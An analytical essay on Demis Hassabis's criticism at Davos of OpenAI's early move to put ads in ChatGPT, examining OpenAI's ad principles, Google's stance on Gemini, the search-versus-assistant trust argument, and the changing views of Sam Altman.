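# Demis Hassabis's Criticism of OpenAI's Early Move into ChatGPT Ads

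## What Hassabis said at Davos, and what OpenAI had announced

On 21 January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he was "a little bit surprised" that OpenAI had moved so early to put ads in its chatbot, ChatGPT. He was speaking to the journalist Ina Fried at Axios House, the news site Axios's venue in Davos, Switzerland, during the World Economic Forum's annual meeting. He also said that Google had no current plans to put ads in Gemini, its competing AI assistant.

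Google DeepMind is the part of Google that develops its main AI models. Hassabis co-founded the original company, DeepMind, in London in 2010, and Google bought it in January 2014 for roughly $500 million, according to *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025). DeepMind became famous for AlphaGo, a program that beat the world champion at the board game Go, and for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and earned Hassabis a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

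OpenAI, led by Sam Altman, is the San Francisco company that released ChatGPT in November 2022. By late 2025, Altman was saying that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT each week, most of them on the free version. That December, Newsday reported that the company did not make a profit and had committed more than $1 trillion to the cloud computing providers and chipmakers its systems depend on.

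### The interviews

Axios reported the remark in *DeepMind CEO "surprised" OpenAI moved so fast on ads*. Search Engine Journal's *Why Google Gemini Has No Ads Yet* transcribes more of it, quoting Hassabis as "a little bit surprised they've moved so early into that". The Axios headline uses "fast" where he said "early". He told Fried that ads had paid for much of the consumer internet and did not object to advertising as such, but he had doubts about ads inside an assistant that people need to trust.

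He had said much the same the day before. On Tuesday 20 January he spoke to Alex Heath, who writes the technology newsletter Sources, in front of a live audience at Brunswick Home, on the sidelines of the forum. Heath (2026), in *Google's AI boss*, quoted his reaction to OpenAI's plan: "It's interesting they've gone for that so early." Hassabis then guessed at a motive, though he offered no inside knowledge of OpenAI's accounts: "Maybe they feel they need to make more revenue." This is the more pointed of the two comments, because it treats the ads as a sign of financial need, whereas OpenAI had presented them as a way to give more people access to its models.

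Heath wrote the following week, in *Demis Hassabis on what's next for Google DeepMind*, that the exchange had gone viral after he put it in his newsletter. Some of the coverage conflated the two interviews. For example, the headline of 9to5Google's *Google DeepMind CEO reiterates ‘no plans’ for Gemini ads* describes Hassabis as "surprised", but the article quotes only the conversation with Heath, in which he used the word "interesting".

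Hassabis discussed the subject again in a third Davos conversation, a live recording of the Big Technology podcast with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz. Kantrowitz published the transcript, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, on 29 January 2026.

Hassabis told Heath that Google had no plans "at the moment" for ads in Gemini, told Fried that it had no "current" plans, and told Kantrowitz that it would watch the outcome of OpenAI's experiment very carefully. None of these statements was a promise that Gemini would stay free of ads, and 9to5Google pointed out at the time that Google had never made one.

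### OpenAI's announcement of 16 January

Hassabis was reacting to *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), a blog post that OpenAI had published on the Friday before the forum. In it, Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, wrote that the company would start testing ads in the United States "in the coming weeks". The test would cover logged-in adults on the Free plan or Go, the cheapest paid plan.

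OpenAI had launched Go in 171 countries since the previous August, and in the same post it announced Go's US launch at $8 a month. The more expensive plans and the versions for businesses would stay free of ads. *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (Goldman, 2026) gives the prices of the two more expensive plans that individuals usually buy: $20 a month for Plus and $200 for Pro.

Ads would appear at the bottom of ChatGPT's answers, labelled and separate from the text, and only when an advertiser had a product or service relevant to the conversation. Users could dismiss an ad or ask why it had appeared. One mock-up in Simo's post showed a sponsored listing for hot sauce from a grocer called Harvest Groceries below ChatGPT's recipes for a Mexican dinner party. Another showed a listing for holiday cottages below an answer about a trip to Santa Fe, with a chat window beside it where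 the traveller could ask about the cottages. OpenAI was therefore already considering ads that let users ask questions, although it planned to start with static ones.

The company also said it would not show ads to users who said they were under 18 or whom its systems predicted to be under 18, or near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics. Simo listed five principles for the ads. The one that matters most in the dispute with Hassabis is answer independence, the promise that advertisers do not influence ChatGPT's answers.

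When Hassabis spoke, the test had not started, so he was judging a plan and some pictures. OpenAI began the test on 9 February, nineteen days after the Axios interview. Its January post had said that ads would match the current conversation, and mentioned personalisation only as something a user could turn off. *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), published on the day the test began, said that OpenAI would also match ads to a user's past chats and past behaviour with ads. It also said that people on the Free plan could switch ads off without paying if they accepted fewer free messages a day.

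### How OpenAI came to advertising

OpenAI had spent much of the previous two years moving towards advertising, which Altman, its chief executive, had at first opposed. At Harvard University in May 2024, he called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" and described advertising as a last resort for the company. Digiday's *From hatred to hiring* traces how OpenAI's position changed after that. In December 2024, the finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that OpenAI had no active plans for advertising but was open to new sources of revenue. By mid-2025, Altman was saying on the company's podcast that he was not totally against ads, though they would take a lot of care to get right.

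OpenAI's hiring was a firmer sign of its advertising plans than interviews were. In May 2025 OpenAI named Simo to run its applications business, and she started in August. She had spent a decade at Meta, where she worked on the launch of ads in Facebook's news feed, and had then led the grocery delivery company Instacart. In September, Heath (2025) reported in *OpenAI is looking for an ads chief* that Simo was meeting candidates, including some former Facebook colleagues, to lead a new team that would bring ads to ChatGPT. The person she chose would oversee all of OpenAI's revenue sources, including subscriptions.

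Digiday also counts an OpenAI job listing from 24 September as a step toward ads in ChatGPT, but the evidence for this is weaker. The listing was for an engineer to work on a "paid marketing platform". According to PPC Land, the engineer would build tools for managing OpenAI's own marketing campaigns and connect them to the big advertising platforms, so the job was about buying ads for ChatGPT elsewhere. Industry insiders speculated that OpenAI might later turn such tools into a product for other advertisers, but the listing did not describe a system for selling ad space inside ChatGPT.

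Work on advertising then paused, or at least slowed. In mid-November Google released Gemini 3, which did well on tests of reasoning, mathematics and coding, and said that the Gemini app had reached 650 million monthly users in October. On Monday 1 December Altman sent his staff a memo declaring a "code red", an order to put more people and resources into improving ChatGPT. Google had used the same phrase three years earlier, when ChatGPT appeared. Altman's memo postponed advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse.

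The public knows about the memo only through news reports. The Information and The Wall Street Journal both reported that it delayed advertising. Bloomberg's reporters had their own source for the push to improve ChatGPT, but Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) credits The Information for the part about ads. Whatever the exact terms, the delay was short, since Simo's announcement came less than seven weeks after the memo.

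Dan Taylor, Google's vice-president for global ads, had already said that there were no plans for ads in the Gemini app. He said so in December, when he denied a report in the trade magazine Adweek, and again to Business Insider in January. Goldman places the January statement two days before OpenAI's announcement. At Davos, Hassabis repeated Google's position and added his opinion of OpenAI's decision and an explanation of why an assistant might be a poor place for ads.

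### The products and the kinds of ad

Google's statements covered only the Gemini app, its stand-alone AI assistant. Google kept ads out of that app but placed them in AI features of Google Search. It began in 2024 with AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of ordinary search results, and added ads in 2025 to AI Mode, a conversational version of Search that lets people ask follow-up questions. AI Mode and the Gemini app can look much alike to users, since both answer typed questions in fluent paragraphs. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that his answer concerned "the Gemini app specifically".

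PPC Land reported an example Taylor gave of how ads work in AI Mode. A new runner asks how to prepare for a marathon later in the year. An ad for running shoes at that point could feel intrusive, so Google would prefer to wait until the runner is further into training and closer to a purchase. It looks for commercial intent, which means anything a user writes that suggests they may want to buy something. A runner asking the same questions in the Gemini app would see no ads at any stage.

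Ads also differ in the information used to choose them. A contextual ad depends only on the current conversation and perhaps a few basic facts, such as the user's rough location. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* gives the example of a free-plan user who asks ChatGPT for help choosing a mattress and gets an ad because of that question. A personalised ad also draws on stored information about the user. If the same person had told ChatGPT a month earlier about furnishing a first flat, the system could use that chat to choose an ad today. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, users who turn personalisation off still get ads, but the system can use only the current chat to choose them. The difference is relevant to Hassabis's worry because an assistant with a great deal of information about a person has far more to personalise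 with than a search engine that receives a few words at a time.

In OpenAI's mock-up, ChatGPT writes the recipes and a separate system adds a labelled box underneath advertising hot sauce. A sponsored answer would instead include the paid content in the text the model writes. The recipe itself would call for Harvest Groceries' hot sauce because the grocer had paid for the mention, and a reader might be unable to tell that sentence from the rest. OpenAI's promise of answer independence rules this out.

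Some formats fall in between. In January 2026 Google began a trial of Direct Offers, which shows discounts in AI Mode to shoppers who seem about to buy. Google later said advertisers would supply products, promotions and limits, and its Gemini model would assemble a deal, such as a product bundle, to suit each search. The AI then composes part of the ad, even if the advertiser has no say over the answer around it.

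The last term, AGI, stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people across most intellectual work. Hassabis sets the bar higher than many do. He told Kantrowitz that AGI would need every human cognitive ability, including the kind that let Einstein arrive at general relativity. A program that could only solve problems other people had posed would not qualify. He put AGI five to ten years away, while Axios noted that some of his peers at OpenAI and Anthropic, another leading AI company, thought it could arrive in 2026 or 2027. The disagreement was a large enough theme of the week that Kahn (2026) devoted a report to it, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*.

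OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and Simo's post presented advertising as a means to that end. But Hassabis, in his conversation with Kantrowitz, asked why a company that believed AGI was just around the corner would bother with ads.

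## Hassabis's reasons for caution

Hassabis's doubts about ads in an assistant come down to trust. He gave his reasons in pieces across the three Davos interviews and never set them out as a formal argument. Put together, they run roughly as follows:

1. An assistant should work for the individual who uses it.
2. It can do that well only if people share a great deal with it, and they will share that much only with an assistant they trust.
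3. Their trust depends on confidence that the assistant recommends things for their benefit.
4. An advertiser pays to promote its own product, whether or not that product is the best choice for the person asking.
5. No company has yet worked out how to combine ads with an assistant without weakening that trust.
6. Trust is hard to win back, so a company does better to improve its assistant first and watch how users respond to ads elsewhere.

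Hassabis told Kantrowitz that people might want to share their lives with an assistant. He told Heath, as quoted by 9to5Google, that they would want its recommendations to be "unbiased and untainted". He told Axios that "no one's really got a full answer" yet to how ads fit in.

Hassabis said less about how an advertiser's aims would get into the assistant's advice. He warned Kantrowitz only that the advertising model could "bleed into" the assistant's work and confuse users about what it was recommending. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, suggests that this could happen through training. If a company tunes a model to bring in ad revenue, users cannot be sure that its answers put accuracy ahead of profit. For example, a company might test two versions of a model and keep the one that earns more per conversation. If that version earns more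 because it steers people towards shopping slightly more often, the answers have become biased without any advertiser asking for it. OpenAI's promise of answer independence would rule this out if the company kept it, but users cannot tell from a single answer whether it has.

Users can also lose trust over suggestions that nobody paid to place. TechCrunch's *Google DeepMind CEO is 'surprised' OpenAI is rushing forward with ads* describes a feature that OpenAI tested in December 2025, which suggested apps during chats. Users complained that the suggestions felt like intrusive ads. OpenAI said the suggestions had "no financial component" but turned them off anyway. TechCrunch also mentions that customers rejected Amazon's attempts to put ads into its voice assistant, Alexa. These anecdotes are about irritation and don't measure trust, but they suggest that a company can annoy people just by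 seeming to sell to them.

Hassabis's idea of an assistant predates the dispute with OpenAI, so he did not invent it to embarrass a competitor. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind and Google Research, defines an advanced assistant as an artificial agent that plans and acts on a user's behalf, in line with what the user expects. It warns that fluent conversation and heavy personalisation make such a system more helpful but also leave people open to inappropriate influence. However, the paper also says that assistants should respond to the competing claims of users, developers and society. A developer's need to cover its costs is arguably one of those claims, and OpenAI could appeal to it.

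Hassabis's argument is weakest in its last step, from "nobody has a full answer" to "wait". OpenAI could accept everything before that and conclude that somebody should run a small test with labelled ads, which is more or less what it had announced. If every company waited, none would learn anything, and Google's plan to watch depended on a competitor running the experiment. The best reply on Hassabis's behalf is that a company that waits too long loses some revenue and can add ads later, while one that moves too early may lose its users' confidence for years. That is a good reason to start slowly but a weaker reason not to start at all.

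Google could also learn only a limited amount by watching. Complaints and cancelled accounts would show whether people found the ads annoying, but much less about a small bias in the recommendations, because people seldom find out that they ended up with a slightly worse product.

### Search and assistants

Fried asked Hassabis why these concerns should not also apply to Google Search, which has carried ads for most of its history. Hassabis answered that search was a "completely different use case". According to Search Engine Journal's transcript, he said that with search "we know what your intent is basically", so Google can show something helpful. An assistant, by contrast, is supposed to know a lot about a person and help with many parts of their life.

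Shopping for a mattress illustrates what he had in mind. Someone who types "medium-firm double mattress under £600" into a search engine has said what they want and what they will spend, and is probably ready to buy. A shop that sells such a mattress can show them a relevant ad among several competing links, and most people know that shops pay for those positions. The search engine may hold other data about the person, but the query is enough to choose a sensible ad.

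Now suppose the same person has talked to an assistant most evenings for two months, and has mentioned waking at four in the morning, a sore back, money worries and a move to a new flat in the spring. One night they ask whether a new mattress would help. The best answer might be to see a physiotherapist, wait until after the move, or spend nothing, but a mattress company gains only if they buy. The assistant will probably give one or two suggestions where a search engine would give a page of links, so the person has less to compare them with. Because the advice draws on things they have confided, they may also trust it more than a search result, and some of that trust may pass to an ad placed directly underneath.

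OpenAI's rule against ads near health topics might keep an ad out of this conversation, but only if the system recognised that a question about a mattress was partly about a bad back. NYU Stern's centre doubts that a model can reliably identify sensitive topics among billions of very personal questions.

Hassabis's case is even stronger if the person tells the assistant to "choose one and order it". They may never see the alternatives, and a label on an ad doesn't help someone who isn't looking at the screen. Gabriel and colleagues were writing about assistants that act in this way, and Hassabis said he wanted to build them. The ads OpenAI announced in January 2026 were for a less demanding situation, in which a person reads an answer and sees a box below it.

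However, the difference Hassabis described is between kinds of requests, and search engines and chatbots receive both kinds. The person with the sore back could open a new chat and type the same words they would have typed into a search engine, and their intent would be just as clear. They could also type "why do I wake up at four with a sore back" into Google, which is a personal question that doesn't obviously suggest they want to buy something.

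Personal information does not clearly separate search from assistants either. TechCrunch reported that in the week of the Davos interviews, Google began letting people connect their Gmail and Photos to AI Mode so that it could tailor its answers to them. The Gemini app had just gained a similar feature. AI Mode, a search product that already carried ads, was gaining the kind of personal knowledge that Hassabis gave as a reason for caution about ads in assistants.

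Google's founders had raised an earlier objection to ads in search itself. In an appendix to *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, Brin and Page (1998) wrote that they expected search engines funded by ads to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". On the prototype they had built at Stanford University, one of the top results for "cellular phone" was a study of how phone calls distract drivers. They argued that a search engine that took money for phone ads would have trouble justifying that result to its advertisers.

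Another of their examples is harder to reconcile with Hassabis's argument. They noticed that a major search engine did not return a large airline's homepage when someone searched for the airline by name. The airline had bought an expensive ad linked to that search. A better search engine would have made the ad unnecessary and might have lost the revenue. Few queries show intent more clearly than a company's name, yet the search engine had a reason to serve the user badly. Knowing what someone wants makes it easier to choose a relevant ad but does not remove the conflict of interest.

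Brin and Page also thought that a search engine could slightly favour "friendly" companies in its results and that this would be very hard to detect. They concluded that the world needed a transparent search engine in the academic realm. Simon points out in *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots* that Google instead came to earn most of its revenue from ads. This history may show that people will accept ads when a company labels them and keeps them apart from the results, as OpenAI plans to do in ChatGPT. But it may also show how readily a company sets aside its concerns about ads once they bring in money.

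The remaining differences between an assistant and a search engine are ones of degree. An assistant often has more personal information and offers fewer alternatives, and people may eventually let it act without checking what it does. Each of these makes a biased recommendation more harmful. None is unique to the Gemini app, and they barely apply when someone asks ChatGPT a short question about which mattress to buy.

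### What he conceded

Hassabis objected to the timing of OpenAI's move and to the risk of poor execution, but he did not rule out ads in assistants. He granted that ads had paid for much of the consumer internet, and he told Axios that they could be useful if done well and that ads in an assistant "can be done right". He told Heath that combining ads with an assistant "could work", although there were many ways to do it badly.

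Hassabis did not rule out introducing ads later. In *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, a fuller version of the Davos interview, Kantrowitz noted that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said the company had some ideas about how to do advertising well, and asked how Google would approach it. "We're still brainstorming that", Hassabis replied. He mentioned glasses and other devices as possible sources of revenue and said Google had not reached any strong conclusions. Kantrowitz then said he had read that Google had told advertisers to expect ads in Gemini in 2026. Hassabis answered, "We have no current plans. That's all I can say."

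These answers fit a company that expected to decide about ads in its assistant later and wanted more information first. A company firmly opposed to such ads would have no need to brainstorm about them. The answers are also consistent with the trust argument, which is an argument for care.

### Whether Google could simply afford to wait

The obvious objection is that a company that already depends on ad revenue can easily be patient. OpenAI's head of policy, Chris Lehane, raised it within two days of the Heath interview. At a breakfast Heath describes in Sources' *Davos kicks off the AI turf war*, Lehane said that somebody has to pay for the computing if people are going to have access. He added that he would gladly discuss the subject with "the biggest online advertising platform in the world".

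Explaining Google's patience, Hassabis told Fried, "We don't feel any immediate pressure to make knee-jerk decisions like that." In TechCrunch's longer quotation, he attributed this to DeepMind's habit of being "scientific, and rigorous, and thoughtful" about each step it takes, in both its products and its research.

Both accounts can be true, and Google's money explains much of the lack of pressure. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), which draws on Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, credits Google's cash with letting DeepMind's scientists do long-range research with less worry about revenue. Google was also borrowing a smaller share of what it spent on AI than the other giant cloud companies. OpenAI was projecting a $14 billion loss for 2026 and trying to show that it had a sustainable business before going public.

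According to Mallaby, Hassabis once tried to give up that protection. He and his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman secured a $1 billion pledge from the investor Reid Hoffman towards making DeepMind independent again, and lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to let them go. If they had succeeded, Hassabis would have had to find the money for his models elsewhere, and he might have seen ads differently.

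This objection doesn't make the trust argument wrong, because whether ads would damage an assistant doesn't depend on who says so or how rich their employer is. But it does weaken Hassabis's case for waiting, which is much stronger for Google than for OpenAI. Waiting costs Google little, because search ads can pay for the Gemini app while it earns nothing from ads of its own. OpenAI has no such business, so each month of waiting means raising more from investors, charging users more or giving free users less.

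Google also stood to gain from the contrast, since free users who disliked the ads in ChatGPT might switch to Gemini. The Gemini app showed no ads, but the business behind it relied on ads shown elsewhere.

The decision was also not Hassabis's alone. Google's position depended on its assessment of its finances and competitors, which could change faster than one executive's views. In August 2026, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, would run the unit and report to Pichai. At the time, Google's main new model was months late, and several leading researchers had left for competitors.

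### OpenAI's need for revenue

Hassabis was probably right to guess that OpenAI felt it needed more revenue. Simon similarly points to very high costs, impatient investors, and the fact that most people do not pay for a chatbot and perhaps never will. Lehane hardly disputed this, since his defence was that computing costs money. Heath thought that OpenAI was putting "a nice bit of spin" on a financial decision by presenting it as a democratic virtue.

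Hassabis was still speaking as a competitor. Heath left Davos with the impression that the other leading AI companies had decided to gang up on OpenAI. Altman had skipped the forum and was reportedly in the Middle East raising tens of billions of dollars, so a hint that OpenAI was short of money could do some damage.

OpenAI could also need the money without the ads being bad for users. Newspapers and broadcasters have needed ad revenue for generations, and some have kept advertising separate from their reporting. But a company under financial strain may start with a cautious design and then find it hard to resist adding a second ad, giving ads a more prominent position or loosening the rules about topics. Hassabis did not make this argument, but it would connect his comment about revenue to his concern about trust. It is a prediction about OpenAI's later behavior, which nobody could test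 in January.

### Ads and the approach of AGI

Hassabis also commented on motive in the interview with Kantrowitz, who brought up a joke from social media: these people are nowhere close to AGI if their business model is advertising. "I think those are tells", Hassabis said, adding that actions speak louder than words. If Altman and others believed that AGI was around the corner, he asked, "why would you bother with ads then?"

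He was returning to an earlier part of the conversation. Kantrowitz had told him that Altman considered AGI under-defined and wished everyone could agree that the industry had already "whooshed by" it on the way to superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability. Hassabis rejected this and said that AGI should not become "a marketing term for commercial gain". So when he asked about ads, he was partly accusing OpenAI of not believing its own claims.

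OpenAI's decision to build an ad business suggests that it did not expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a year or two. AGI, a system that could do everything the best human minds can do, would be worth far more than any advertising business. A company that expected to have it that soon would put its best people to work on it rather than use their time, or its users' goodwill, to sell ads.

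This argument has some merit. An ad business takes years to build, and building one makes most sense for a company that expects to sell ads for a long time. It also competes with other projects, as the delay under Altman's "code red" had shown.

But the inference leaves out the cost of getting there. A company that expects AGI in two years still has to pay for two years of chips, electricity and salaries before the valuable system exists. *The Enshittification of ChatGPT Has Begun*, a Fintech Brain Food newsletter critical of the ads, cites figures from OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, indicating that the company's computing and revenue had both roughly tripled in a year. Growth like that does not close a gap between costs and revenue. If a company spends $30 billion and takes in $20 billion, tripling both figures increases its shortfall from $10 billion to $30 billion. It then needs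 a new source of income or more money from investors, who are more willing to invest when they expect such a source. Simon writes that companies pursuing AGI face the same commercial pressures that shaped every earlier technology platform.

How much ads can help fund OpenAI's work depends on when AGI arrives. If it arrived within a year, an ad business that began as a small test in February 2026 could pay for very little of that work, and Hassabis's question would be fair. If AGI is five to ten years away, as he told Kantrowitz, ads have time to bring in a lot of money. OpenAI's decision therefore looks more sensible under Hassabis's forecast than under Altman's.

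A company might also think AGI is quite likely to come within two years and still want a business that can survive if it doesn't. Building that business shows only that the company isn't certain, which is a much weaker conclusion than the one in the joke.

Hassabis and Altman were also using the term "AGI" differently. A system that met Hassabis's strict definition might well make ad revenue look trivial. By Altman's looser definition, the industry has more or less passed AGI, and Fortune (2026) reports him saying that we are beginning to slip past it. If that is what AGI means, it has arrived without covering OpenAI's costs, and OpenAI can sell ads without contradicting itself. Hassabis can fairly complain that such a definition makes the word meaningless, but he cannot use his stricter one to show that OpenAI is insincere unless OpenAI was claiming to be near AGI in his sense.

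Even an AGI that met his standard would cost money to run, and OpenAI's stated aim is for it to benefit everyone, including people who do not pay. The company could in principle cover free use with earnings from science or business customers, but it could also use ads.

If ads are a "tell" about what a company believes, Google's ads should count as well. Hassabis put the chance of AGI within the decade at 50% in a joint appearance at Davos with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In May he told Axios (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026) that he still broadly expected it around 2030 and now thought 2029 possible. Google kept expanding its advertising throughout this period, and later in the year Google DeepMind posted a job for an engineer to bring ads to Gemini. More likely, OpenAI and Google both took AGI seriously and also wanted the revenue.

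## OpenAI's case for advertising

OpenAI's case for ads starts from the fact that most ChatGPT users do not pay for it. According to Tom's Guide's *People want to use a lot of AI* (2026), an OpenAI insider told the Financial Times that roughly 5% of users had paid accounts and brought in about 70% of the company's revenue. Answering the other 95% also takes computing power. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* gives an estimate of more than $9 billion for OpenAI's computing in 2025, though that covers everything the company ran, not just free chats. If these users won't pay, OpenAI can limit what they get or find someone else to pay, such as advertisers.

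When the company announced the ads, Altman wrote on X that many people "want to use a lot of AI and don't want to pay", and that he hoped a business model like this could work. Simo argued in her announcement that who gets access to very capable AI will affect whether it expands opportunity or reinforces existing divides. When the test began in February, OpenAI added that keeping the Free and Go plans fast and reliable took significant infrastructure, which ads would help fund.

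Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, defended the plan on a panel in Davos on 21 January, the same day as Hassabis's interview with Axios. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026) reports her argument that OpenAI needed to "create a strong business model" to bring AI to the wider population. She said the company's mission was AGI "for the benefit of humanity, not for the benefit of humanity who can pay". Hassabis had guessed the day before that OpenAI wanted more revenue, and Friar in effect agreed.

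The Free plan's ad-free option gives some support to the argument that ads widen access, because users who accept ads get more free messages a day than those who turn them off. But OpenAI could have created that gap either by raising the limit for users who see ads or by lowering it for those who don't, and only raising it would widen access.

A free user in a rich country is also likely to earn OpenAI more from ads than one in a poor country, because advertisers generally pay more to reach people with money to spend. OpenAI first sold ads only in the United States, although Go was already available in 171 countries. For ads to help the people Friar had in mind, OpenAI would have to spend some of what it earned from wealthier users on poorer ones.

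Ads also fit awkwardly with a principle Friar had set out three days before the panel. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, Friar (2026) described students using ChatGPT for homework and parents using it to manage budgets. As Digital Commerce 360 (2026) summarises her post, OpenAI had matched its revenue model to the value its AI delivers, through subscriptions, workplace plans, usage fees for developers, and a free plan supported by advertising and commerce. But ad revenue depends on the value to the advertiser. A student may get a great deal from ChatGPT and earn OpenAI almost nothing, while someone comparing mattresses could earn it much more.

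### What the five principles commit OpenAI to

In the January announcement, OpenAI listed five principles for its ads. They differ a lot in how much they bind the company.

**Mission alignment** is OpenAI's promise that its pursuit of advertising will always support its mission and make AI more accessible. The promise does not commit OpenAI to anything measurable, such as spending a set share of ad revenue on free users or keeping the free allowance above a certain level. OpenAI could spend the money on training its next model and still describe that as serving the mission.

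**Answer independence** is a more specific promise that rules out sponsored answers and requires OpenAI to label ads and keep them separate from ChatGPT's text. OpenAI also says it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user. In the announcement, OpenAI did not offer an outside audit or explain how anyone could check this. Because the promise was about ads, it is also unclear whether it would cover commissions OpenAI earned on purchases of products ChatGPT had recommended.

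Under **conversation privacy**, OpenAI promises to keep chats private from advertisers and never to sell users' data to them. It said in February that advertisers would receive only totals, such as views or clicks. The promise doesn't stop OpenAI from using the chats to choose ads, or advertisers from sending data to OpenAI. By August, OpenAI was offering advertisers a "pixel", typically code on a shop's website that reports what visitors do there, and "custom audiences", usually groups of people an advertiser already wants to reach. OpenAI had promised guardrails against narrow targeting, without defining "narrow".

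**Choice and control** lets users turn off personalisation and clear the data OpenAI uses for ads. It also contains the firmest long-term commitment of the five, that OpenAI will always offer a way to avoid ads, including an ad-free paid plan. But it doesn't fix the price of that plan. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* points out that OpenAI could extend ads to other paid plans and still keep this commitment, as long as one paid plan stayed ad-free. Subscribers to the paid Go plan already see ads, and OpenAI said they could avoid them by upgrading to Plus or Pro.

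**Long-term value** commits OpenAI not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and to put users' trust and experience ahead of revenue. The first promise addresses a common complaint about social media, where companies earn more the longer people scroll. But OpenAI could keep it and still optimise for the number of chats or how often people click on ads. The second promise matters most when trust and revenue conflict, but OpenAI did not say how it would measure trust or who would decide in those cases.

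The rules against showing ads to under-18s and near sensitive topics were not among the five principles. OpenAI introduced both with the words "during our test". Tom's Guide noticed in January that this wording left the company free to change the rules later. In February, OpenAI said it would "expand responsibly as safeguards mature".

### How the wording changed by August

On 31 August, OpenAI announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that its ad business had passed an annualised run rate of $1 billion. The announcement repeated some of the January promises and omitted others. Two of the omitted promises had appeared two weeks earlier in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026), so the table includes both.

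| January promise | 18 August | 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| Ads do not influence answers | Repeated | Repeated |
| Ads are separate and labelled | Repeated | Repeated |
| Chats stay private from advertisers | Repeated | Repeated |
| OpenAI never sells users' data to advertisers | Repeated | Absent |
| Users control personalisation | Repeated | Repeated |
| Users can clear their ad data | Absent | Absent |
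| OpenAI will always offer a way to avoid ads | Ad-free paid plans "available" | Absent |
| OpenAI does not optimise for time spent | Absent | Absent |
| Trust and user experience come before revenue | Trust is "foundational" | Trust is the "North Star" |

A promise missing from the table wasn't necessarily dropped. Both August posts were largely aimed at advertisers, who have little interest in how to avoid ads, and both said that the January principles still guided the company. But the promise about time spent had disappeared from OpenAI's summaries long before August. The February post had a section headed "Long-term value", like the January principle, but it discussed how ads could help people discover products and how OpenAI would make the ads more relevant. It didn't mention time spent or putting trust ahead of revenue.

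The more important changes were in the practices OpenAI described. In January it planned to choose ads using the current conversation. By 31 August it said it might also draw on the user's "broader ChatGPT experience", depending on the country and the user's settings. This change followed from the use of past chats that OpenAI had disclosed in February, and is consistent with its principles, which had always assumed some personalisation.

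OpenAI also said in August that it would explore how businesses could reach people "in more native ways". In February it had said only "new ways". In advertising, a native ad takes the form of the content around it, like a sponsored article in a newspaper. OpenAI could still label such ads, but the more an ad resembles an answer, the more users need to notice the label to tell them apart.

### How Altman's view changed

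Altman first objected to ads partly as a matter of taste and partly over whose interests ChatGPT would serve. In March 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman, "I kind of hate ads just as an aesthetic choice." According to the podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, he also liked knowing that advertisers hadn't influenced the answers people paid for, and that he himself was "not the product". His example of a dystopian future was a ChatGPT that told people what to buy or where to go on holiday. He said he thought OpenAI could have a great business and pay for its computing without ads, but he did not rule them out, and he described his view as a bias.

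He was harsher in his Harvard talk that May. Tubefilter's *OpenAI’s CEO said ads were a “last resort” business model* (2026) quotes him as saying that ads "fundamentally misalign" a user's incentives with those of the company providing the service. Hassabis raised a similar worry at Davos nearly two years later.

By March 2025 Altman had become less certain. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter, suggested that serving billions of consumers meant advertising. Altman answered, "I hope not. I'm not opposed." He said he was more excited about charging a lot for an automated software engineer than about making "some number of dimes" from ads.

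Altman had softened further by that summer. Search Engine Land's *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT pivot* quotes him saying on OpenAI's podcast that he felt Google Search had degraded, although he thought a company could clearly make its money from ads and still be good. In October 2025, he told Thompson in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay* that he used to see internet ads as a sort of tax, but that Instagram ads had helped change his mind. "I love Instagram ads", he said. They had shown him things he would never have found and made him think that "maybe ads don't always suck". He believed OpenAI could probably make an ad product that was good for users but did not yet know what it was. OpenAI announced its ad plan three months later.

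The Instagram argument is fairly weak support for ads in ChatGPT. People scroll through Instagram to be entertained, and a good ad there shows them something they weren't looking for. They use ChatGPT to ask questions, often for advice, and an ad for one of the possible answers can conflict with that advice. Altman's experience suggests that targeted ads can be useful, which Hassabis never denied.

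The cost of the free plan probably explains more. Altman told Thompson in March 2025 that DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose free chatbot had become a sensation that winter, had convinced him to "think differently" about what OpenAI gave free users. He said they would get GPT-5. A better free plan usually costs more to run and gives people less reason to subscribe. In a more critical account, Advisor Perspectives (2026) said that OpenAI had burned through about $8 billion of cash in 2025 and seemed in desperate need of revenue.

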